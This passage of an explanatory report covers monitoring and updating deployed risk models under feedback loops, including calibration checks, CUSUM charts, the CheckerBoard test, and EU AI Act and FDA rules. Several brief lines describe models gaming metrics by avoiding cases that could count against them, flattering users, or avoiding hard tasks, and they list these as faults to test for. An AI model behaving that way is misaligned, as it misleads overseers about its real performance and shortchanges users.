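| Average predictive values | Too few predictions come true overall | A full record of staff's reasons, a real chance of either option for every patient, and a preliminary study |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Too few predictions come true in any one subgroup | The same |
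| Calibration for every kind of patient | Predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient | A full record of staff's reasons |

Hospitals often approve a model based on its average predictive values, which are easy to explain. But an average can stay steady while the model gets worse for one group and better for another. Monitoring subgroups detects this if the hospital has picked the right ones and has enough data to set a standard for each. Each extra subgroup also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the alarm limits have to be wider.

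The calibration check compares each patient's predicted risk, under the treatment they received, with what happened to them. It does not divide by the probability of treatment, so a patient who was very unlikely to get an appointment cannot dominate the result. However, it gives more weight to whichever treatment is more common, and a small group of patients can trigger an alarm. A model that was poorly calibrated from the start can also trigger one, so the hospital should check calibration before monitoring begins.

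The hospital can collect the data while staff decide on follow-up as usual, or it can assign follow-up at random with known probabilities. If staff decide as usual, the two checks on predictive values need a preliminary study, in which clinicians use the model while analysts learn which patients they treat. The resulting estimates become harder to use as the model improves and staff follow it more closely.

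### Which procedures detected a change fastest

Combining the three quantities with the two sources of data gives six procedures. Feng and colleagues simulated these and a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment. After the 500th patient, they changed the true risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. Across the 12 settings, the change affected patients either with or without follow-up, and within that group it affected everyone, a subgroup the monitor already tracked, or a subgroup it did not track.

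The researchers set each procedure's limits so that a sound model would have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients, or two years at a hospital with 2,000 patients a year. The procedures tolerated errors of up to two percentage points.

In the ordinary data, simulated clinicians followed the model closely. When it predicted that an appointment would cut a patient's risk by 30 points, they booked one 86% of the time. In the randomised data, such a patient had a 65% chance of an appointment.

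Of the six procedures that allowed for treatment, the calibration checks were consistently best at detecting the change. Their advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. Subgroup monitoring did better than monitoring averages in some settings and worse in others, depending on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a tracked subgroup.

The naive procedure's speed was erratic. It was the fastest to detect a change in risk that affected everyone, but only because treatment had already lowered its figures before the real change began. In other settings, it was among the slowest. A hospital that tested it only on changes affecting everyone could easily have chosen it.

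Randomisation made little difference to the calibration checks, so Feng and colleagues suggest running them on ordinary data for this model. That would spare the hospital both the preliminary study and the ethical problem of assigning care at random. But the simulated clinicians used only information the monitor also had. Real clinicians rarely do, so the simulations provide little evidence of how well the method would work when staff act on information they never write down.

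### When watching only untreated patients is enough

Some models predict only what will happen under standard care. One example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts prompt doctors to give antibiotics. The obvious way to monitor such a model is to check it only on patients who received no extra treatment, since extra treatment hasn't changed their outcomes.

The mix of untreated patients depends on how much staff trust the model. Suppose 500 patients have a 20% risk and another 500 have a 60% risk, and the model scores them all correctly. Staff treat 50 of the lower-risk patients throughout. They treat 250 of the higher-risk patients at first, but 450 once they come to trust the model.

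| Untreated patients | Scored 20% | Scored 60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 events in 450 | 150 events in 250 | 240 in 700 (34%) |
| Later | 90 events in 450 | 30 events in 50 | 120 in 500 (24%) |

The overall rate falls by ten points although nobody's risk has changed, while the rate within each score stays at 20% or 60%. *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* therefore recommends checking calibration at each level of predicted risk. In one of its simulations, when clinicians' trust shifted, a chart of the overall error rate gave far too many false alarms, while a chart of calibration kept false alarms to the intended rate.

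This works if treatment depends only on the score and any other recorded facts that the analyst takes into account. Then an untreated patient with a score of 60% has the same risk as any other patient with the same score and recorded facts.

Monitoring untreated patients can also work when staff act on unrecorded signs, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 60% have a true risk of 60%, but staff treat the sickest of them, so the untreated ones have a risk of only 30%. If the true risk for that score rises to 70% and staff keep choosing in the same way, the untreated patients' risk rises to 40%. The monitor correctly detects a ten-point rise, though it can't measure the true level. But if staff also get better at spotting the sickest patients and the bias grows from 30 points to 40, the untreated patients' risk stays at 30% and the monitor detects no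 change.

The paper tested a violation of this kind. In the worst case, when staff changed how they chose patients at the same moment as the risk changed, the chance of detecting a change dropped by 30%. The researchers consider this case unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a new disease could change patients' risks and doctors' habits in the same week.

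Even when the assumptions hold, high trust leaves few untreated patients with high scores to monitor. In the simulations, high trust slowed detection considerably when the change was greatest among the highest-risk patients. A method based on inverse probability weights detected nothing, even though it used the true propensities. When risk changed at both ends of the scale, high trust made little difference, because low-risk patients mostly went untreated.

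### Why monitoring needs its own data

A model retrained on a batch of records will usually look well calibrated on that batch, so those records cannot test it fairly. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler problem. If one patient's outcome changes the model, it also changes the next patient's score. Later scores then depend on earlier outcomes, but the paper's false-alarm rate calculation assumes that they do not.

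Their solution is to divide incoming patients between retraining and monitoring. In their main example, 40% go to retraining and 60% to monitoring. If monitoring alone needs the 864 held-out cases calculated earlier, this split raises the number of people the hospital has to hold out to 1,440. An operator who cannot hold out that many people should at least record every prediction before its outcome enters the training data.

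Updating also affects how to interpret a lack of alarms. After a large simulated change, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller one, the monitor went off less than half the time, because the model often corrected itself before enough evidence accumulated. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating. If the model corrects itself first by learning from clean outcomes, patients benefit. But if both the updates and the monitor use exposed records, the model can match contaminated data perfectly and never set off an alarm.

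### A nausea model during COVID-19

The researchers tried their chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation. They then froze the model, used 200 later patients to set a baseline, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated.

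The alarm went off in late 2020, with the chart's limits set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart had been climbing since May, so the change probably began about then. The researchers suggest three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

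Feedback from the model cannot have contributed to the drift, because the team ran the model on past records and no doctor had seen its scores. The chart detected drift in real data months after it began, but the example does not test whether the chart can recognise contamination. The example also does not establish what caused the drift, so a hospital would still have had to investigate each possibility before deciding whether to retrain.

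The team also ran a version that retrained after every ten patients. Its chart gave no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59 in the published paper, or from 0.59 to 0.63 in the 2022 version. This is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems, because the chart's baseline began in July 2019 and monitoring started only in October 2020, so the baseline included the first months of the pandemic. An AUC of 0.59 is also not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

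### Charting the gap between exposed and held-out records

An operator with a held-out group can look for contamination more directly by comparing that group with the exposed cases. Outside changes, such as a new patient population or a faulty laboratory machine, should affect both groups similarly, while changes the model causes should appear mainly in the exposed records.

A group's calibration error in week $t$ is its average predicted risk minus its observed event rate, in percentage points. The gap $g_t$ is the error in exposed records minus the error in held-out records. For example, the model might predict an average risk of 60% for both groups, while 36% of exposed patients and 60% of held-out patients deteriorate. The errors are then 24 and 0, so the gap is 24.

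Small gaps occur by chance, so a cumulative-sum chart (often called CUSUM) adds up only the part of each gap above an allowance $k$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k)$$

The sum never goes below zero, so a run of weeks with low errors cannot offset a later problem. The operator investigates when the sum passes a limit. The table uses invented errors, with an allowance of 2 and a limit of 10.

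| Week | Error, exposed | Error, held-out | Gap | Gap minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

The chart raises an alarm in week five. A rule that required a gap of 8 points in a single week would not have triggered by then. If an outside change in week three had added 10 points to both errors, the gaps and the sum would have been the same.

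A self-fulfilling loop that causes extra events makes the gap negative, so the operator should run a second chart with the sign reversed. For a model meant to prevent the outcome, a steady positive gap also measures its benefit. The alarm then means that exposed records are unsafe for retraining, even though the model may be working well. To look for changes in a known effect, the operator can first subtract the usual gap.

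The chart's reliability depends on the size of the held-out group. Suppose there are 1,000 exposed cases a week and 10% of people have the event. With 100 held-out cases a week, the chart would give a false alarm once every few years on average. With 25, it would give one every few months. The operator could reduce false alarms by using monthly totals or a higher limit, but the chart would then take longer to detect a real change.

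The comparison also misses any feedback that reaches both groups. If fraudsters learn what a filter blocks and change their methods, the held-out payments change along with the others. Similarly, a lender's approvals may attract new kinds of applicant to both groups. The model's error may then rise in both groups, as it would with ordinary drift. To distinguish this feedback from drift, the operator needs a site or region without the model, or a test that deliberately varies what the model does.

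### Cheaper signs

Several warning signs cost little to monitor, although none of them proves that the model is the cause.

One sign of contamination is that past errors predict later ones, as they did for Google Flu Trends. If a model's errors in four successive months are 4, 5, 4 and 6 points, all in the same direction, the model is missing something that persists. Ordinary drift can produce the same pattern. When outcomes take 30 days to appear, one outbreak can also affect several weeks' patients and make neighbouring weeks' errors similar, so it is better to compare errors more than 30 days apart.

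A sudden jump in recorded outcomes when a new version goes live is a more specific sign of contamination, since patients' health is unlikely to change suddenly on the day of a software release. The operator can mark each release on a chart of recorded outcomes and look for jumps. But a release often coincides with staff training or a new screen layout, and slow effects such as changed habits will not produce a jump. Releasing the new version to a random half of users first would separate its effect from anything else that happened that day.

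A falling rate of some behaviour can reveal a problem that quality scores miss, as Cursor found when its agent began to edit less code. A hospital could track how many flagged patients receive treatment and how many low-scoring ones get tests. These rates also affect the monitoring itself. When Feng and colleagues estimate treatment probabilities from ordinary data, they pair the accuracy chart with a check on whether staff have changed whom they treat, because such a change would make the estimates out of date.

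Operators can also use the same cumulative sum to compare their records with a reference measurement, such as blind reviews of readmissions. Growing disagreement between the reference and the hospital's labels suggests that recording has changed. For cases like this, where reliable labels are scarce, Gao and colleagues adapt prediction-powered inference to models that influence their own data. The method combines a limited number of reliable labels with predictions for unlabelled cases, and adjusts the weight given to the predictions in each round.

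### Tests for drift that the model causes

CheckerBoard, the method introduced in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tests for model-caused drift by replacing some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. A lender, for example, could divide applicants into a lower-income and a higher-income half. It would approve everyone in one half and reject everyone in the other for a block of 1,000 applications, then swap the two for the next block, and so on. If approvals attract similar applicants, the approved half should grow during each block. The test compares the first and last 100 cases in each block to check whether the mix of cases shifts with the predictions.

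The operator decides when to swap, so outside events are unlikely to follow the same schedule. In simulations of 100,000 cases, CheckerBoard could distinguish model-caused drift from other drift happening at the same time. It did worse when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps, and it could give wrong results if cases happened to move from one half to the other within a block.

The standard detector ADWIN detected the drift better when it was paired with a model that caused some of it. But ADWIN reacts to any kind of drift, so an operator could not tell from its alarm whether the model was responsible.

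CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of simulations without feedback. The paper describes this as low, but the test was set to a 1% significance level, so the upper end is far more than an operator would expect. The method was also tested on three real datasets with artificial feedback added. It detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in data on drinking water and loans. In credit-card data, where only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent, it detected none. The test is therefore poorly suited to fraud filters, even though criminals' reactions make feedback likely there.

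CheckerBoard was worse at detecting the feedback when another model handled some of the cases and had already pushed the data to a stable state. The researchers conclude that an operator has to run the test before the loop settles. A settled loop still contaminates every batch, so a negative result from a model that has been in use for years would be weak evidence that its data are clean.

CheckerBoard's greatest drawback is that the operator must knowingly make wrong predictions. A shop could do this with product suggestions, but a hospital could not ignore its sickest patients for 1,000 admissions. Small random changes to a prediction, like those Gao and colleagues use to measure feedback, do much less harm. CheckerBoard is most useful where mistakes do little harm and the main worry is that the model changes who turns up, a change that a comparison with held-out cases can miss.

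Later work has not yet filled the gap in real-world testing. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) presents a method for making a classifier withstand model-caused drift, not for detecting it. Gower-Winter and colleagues call for methods that identify patterns of change an operator can act on. CheckerBoard also compares windows, but their criticism of detectors applies less to it because the operator knows exactly when each prediction changed.

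### From a pattern to the next check

Each pattern in the table has more than one possible explanation, so the last column gives the check most likely to tell them apart. When only some people are affected, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a framework for diagnosing which groups the model's accuracy has fallen most for, and why.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
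| Fewer events than predicted in exposed records, but not in held-out ones | Staff prevent the outcome because of the model | Confirm it in the treatment logs, and do not retrain on the exposed outcomes |
| Accuracy holds steady or rises while exposed cases do worse than held-out ones | A self-fulfilling loop | Find out whether low scores or gloomy predictions led staff to withhold care |
| Errors grow equally in both groups | Outside change, or feedback that reaches everyone | Compare with a site that does not use the model |
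| Inputs shift but calibration holds in both groups | A different mix of cases, which may be harmless | Check calibration in subgroups before retraining |
| Recorded outcomes jump on a release date | The new version changed what people do or record | Return a random share of users to the old version |
| Errors keep the same sign for months | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | Compare the records with a reference measurement |
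| Scores improve while the model acts less often | The model avoids cases that could count against it | Count every case, including those with no action |
| Calibration among untreated patients changes when treatment rates do | Staff have changed whom they leave untreated | Randomise treatment near the threshold, where that is ethical |
| Labels move away from independent reviews | The output influences how staff record outcomes | Have reviewers who cannot see the scores relabel a random sample |

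## Deciding whether to release an update, and what regulators require

Monitoring can show that the current model has a problem, but its replacement may have a worse one. Before releasing a retrained model, the operator should compare it with the current one on several kinds of test, because each can miss faults that the others would reveal.

| Test | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
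| Recent held-out cases | The candidate has learned the effects of the model's own outputs | Errors in groups with few held-out cases |
| A fixed set of cases from before deployment | The candidate has lost an old ability | Errors on new kinds of case |
| Behaviours that training could reward wrongly | The candidate flatters users or avoids hard tasks | Bad behaviour that nobody thought to test |

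The older test set guards against slow decline. If the operator accepts any candidate that scores less than one point below the current model, ten successive releases could each lose 0.9 points and pass, leaving the model nine points worse than the original. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one.

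Treatments improve, so a good candidate model may score lower on old cases. A drop is therefore a reason to investigate before rejecting the candidate. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. If 20 candidates are all 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 82% on 1,000 cases by luck. The operator can avoid this by testing the final candidate on cases that were held back until then.

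The operator can also compare the two models without using outcomes. It runs both on the same 10,000 past cases and finds, say, 300 where they would lead to different decisions. Experts then review those 300 without knowing which model led to which decision.

### Setting the pass marks in advance

The operator should set the pass criteria before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on an update can usually find an excuse for a bad score. Under FDA's recommendations, a manufacturer whose update fails its criteria should record the failure and not release the update, but may test again if the cause was unrelated to the planned change.

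Cursor has a rule against a significant drop in Composer's test scores. If "significant" means statistically significant, a test with fewer tasks is easier to pass. With 200 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, a candidate could score seven percentage points lower and still pass, because a drop of that size could be chance.

A stricter rule requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. To rule out a loss of three points, the operator would need about 1,450 tasks, even if both versions scored the same. In one of FDA's examples of such a rule, the maker of an intensive-care alarm wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and has to show that the retrained version's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's.

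A hospital might release a candidate model only if it predicts held-out patients' outcomes better than the current model does, and if its sensitivity on the older cases is at most two percentage points below the original model's. The hospital could also require an explanation for any large change in the number of patients the model flags.

### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

A candidate that passes these tests can go to a random share of users first. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar stages for pathology laboratories, from local validation through a pilot to controlled deployment. It describes this as a practical framework, not a validated standard.

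A small trial release can miss rare harm. If a company gives a new version to 10,000 people and it seriously harms one person in 5,000, there is a 14% chance that it harms nobody in the group. Slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may not appear in a trial lasting a few days. The operator should therefore set a minimum size and length for the trial and specify which results would stop it.

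If the release goes wrong, the operator needs the old version's weights, alarm threshold and data-processing code to restore it quickly. The operator should also keep the exact training data, so that it can rebuild the model without any records later found to be contaminated.

Rolling back to the old model does not undo the newer model's effect on the data. If a faulty version ran for three of the last 12 weeks, about a quarter of the records from those 12 weeks were logged while it was running, and the next retraining could learn from them. The operator can use the version number in each log entry to set those records aside. Users may keep habits they picked up from the faulty version, so records from just after the rollback also need checking.

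### How often to update

Fast updating helps because the training data come from the current model or a very similar one, as at Cursor, and because users spend less time with a known fault. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, add that regular updates can improve a model as well as maintain it. But they warn that training only on recent data can make a model lose what it learned earlier. Some updating methods mathematically guarantee better average performance over several years, but performance can still be worse for some groups of patients or in some periods.

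Updating less often leaves time to observe outcomes. A hospital that updates its readmission model every week will release four more versions before it knows the 30-day outcomes of the first version's first patients. A sensible minimum interval between updates is the time needed to collect enough held-out cases, plus the time their outcomes take to appear. The table uses 864 cases, the number calculated earlier for estimating an event rate of about 10%.

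| System | Held-out cases a year | Time to collect 864 | Wait for outcomes | Minimum interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals' readmission model | 2,000 (10% of patients) | 5 months | 1 month | About 6 months |
| National lender's default model | 10,000 (1% of applicants) | 1 month | 12 months | About 13 months |

Measuring an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring how well it predicts five-day survival. This works as an early warning but is a weaker basis for releasing an update, because a treatment might delay deaths beyond the fifth day without preventing them.

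*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* recommends updating models periodically, after a full evaluation, rather than continuously. This is good advice for models that learn from outcomes that take a long time to appear. But it should not delay a rollback, which needs no new training data and can be done within hours.

### Who can block a release

Good user metrics make a release hard to stop, as when OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. At least one person should have the power to block an update without having to show that users will dislike it. That person should not report to the team that built the update or earn a bonus that depends on usage.

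Feng and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest when a company monitors its own medical model. They want an independent body to do the monitoring, and they want regulators to be able to suspend a model's licence if its performance drifts substantially at several sites.

A veto can also do harm, because blocking a good update leaves users with the old model's faults. As a compromise, an objection could pause the release until someone tests the specific concern, and an executive who overruled the objection would have to give written reasons. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best.

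### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

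As of December 2026, this rule does not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July without changing Article 15. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education
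- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, so an old model that is regularly retrained might remain exempt for years.

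It is also unclear whether accurate warnings that lead to successful treatment, like those for the 100 flagged patients, count as "possibly biased outputs" under Article 15(4). Nor is it clear whether a model "continues to learn" if its provider retrains it offline once a year. Article 10 fits the case of the warnings better, because it requires providers to examine their datasets for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

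The Act does not set a test for feedback or an acceptable level of it. A provider could make a good case with a causal diagram, an estimate of the feedback's strength, results on held-out cases and a record of the corrections it made. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance. At least one of these tests should use clean data. Article 12 requires the system to support automatic logging but does not specifically require the logs to show what staff did after seeing an output, so a provider could comply and still be unable to measure feedback.

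The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where providers of AI in regulated products can follow equivalent EU product rules instead.

The 2026 amendments also help auditors check whether a feedback loop harms a particular ethnic group. The new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk.

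### FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise a set of changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then update the device without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device's intended use stays the same.

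FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations as nonbinding, but FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan.

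A plan can include automatic updates, and FDA suggests that manufacturers limit what these updates may change. However, Healthcare Dive reported in November 2024 that an FDA official said the agency had authorised plans but no adaptive AI device.

FDA's December 2024 guidance is much more specific about testing than the AI Act. A manufacturer can meet its main recommendations by using separate test data, setting acceptance criteria in advance, and comparing the updated device with both the original and latest versions. The manufacturer should also state what will trigger retraining and how often it expects to update the device. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will have a plan for rolling back an update.

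None of the text's sample questions is about whether the device has changed the outcomes it will learn from. The closest is whether errors in the reference standard are correlated with the device's errors, which could happen if the doctors who supply the labels have seen its output. But that question does not cover a patient who stays well because the device raised an alarm.

FDA also asks how manufacturers will add newer data, so that their tests reflect current patients and standards of care. Once hospitals use a device widely, current care includes the device's own effects. As with the 100 flagged patients, a contaminated candidate could then pass while an accurate model appears to fail. Keeping the test records separate from the training records would not help, because both would contain the device's effects.

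*Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan with this weakness. The model, Vent.io, predicts which intensive-care patients will need a ventilator. If its AUC over a month falls below 0.85, the plan is to retrain it on the previous four months of data. In a one-month silent test in San Diego, the AUC was 0.908, so the model needed no retraining. On records from another hospital the AUC was 0.73, and retraining on some of those records raised it to 0.873.

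Once staff can see the alerts, successful treatment could lower the AUC enough to trigger retraining on four months of exposed records. The protocol has no step for separating out the outcomes that alerts have changed. The monthly check is also imprecise. Only 16 of the 276 intensive-care stays in the silent test led to ventilation, so the AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.1 if each stay counts once.

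### What the rules leave out

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's 2024 text specifies how to measure feedback, how much is acceptable, whether to keep a held-out group, or how long to wait between updates. Neither gives an independent tester inside the company the power to block a release.

Many systems that learn from their own effects fall outside both sets of rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the AI Act's high-risk fields. The Act's credit category excludes fraud detection. Video recommenders, coding agents and general chatbots are not normally high-risk unless their providers intend them for one of the listed uses. FDA's plans apply only to medical devices, and US law does not count some health software as a device. Neither set of rules therefore covers a credit model used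 only in the United States, though the AI Act will cover a similar model in the EU.

### Documents an auditor should ask for

1. The causal diagram, with sample log entries showing the model version, the action taken and its propensity.
2. The latest estimate of the feedback's strength, with its margin of error.
3. The held-out group's size and selection method, and any ways the model could have influenced it.
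4. The release criteria, dated to show that the team set them before seeing the results.
5. Test results for every candidate, including rejected ones, compared with the current and original models.
6. The rules for stopping a staged release, and the results of the latest one.
7. Any objections to the release, with the name of the person who made the final decision and their reasons.
8. Proof that the operator can restore the previous version, and a list of the records it has set aside from faulty versions.
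9. For a high-risk system in the EU, the technical documentation on Articles 10 and 15 and the plan for monitoring after release.
10. For a US medical device with a change control plan, the authorised plan and a record of every change made under it.
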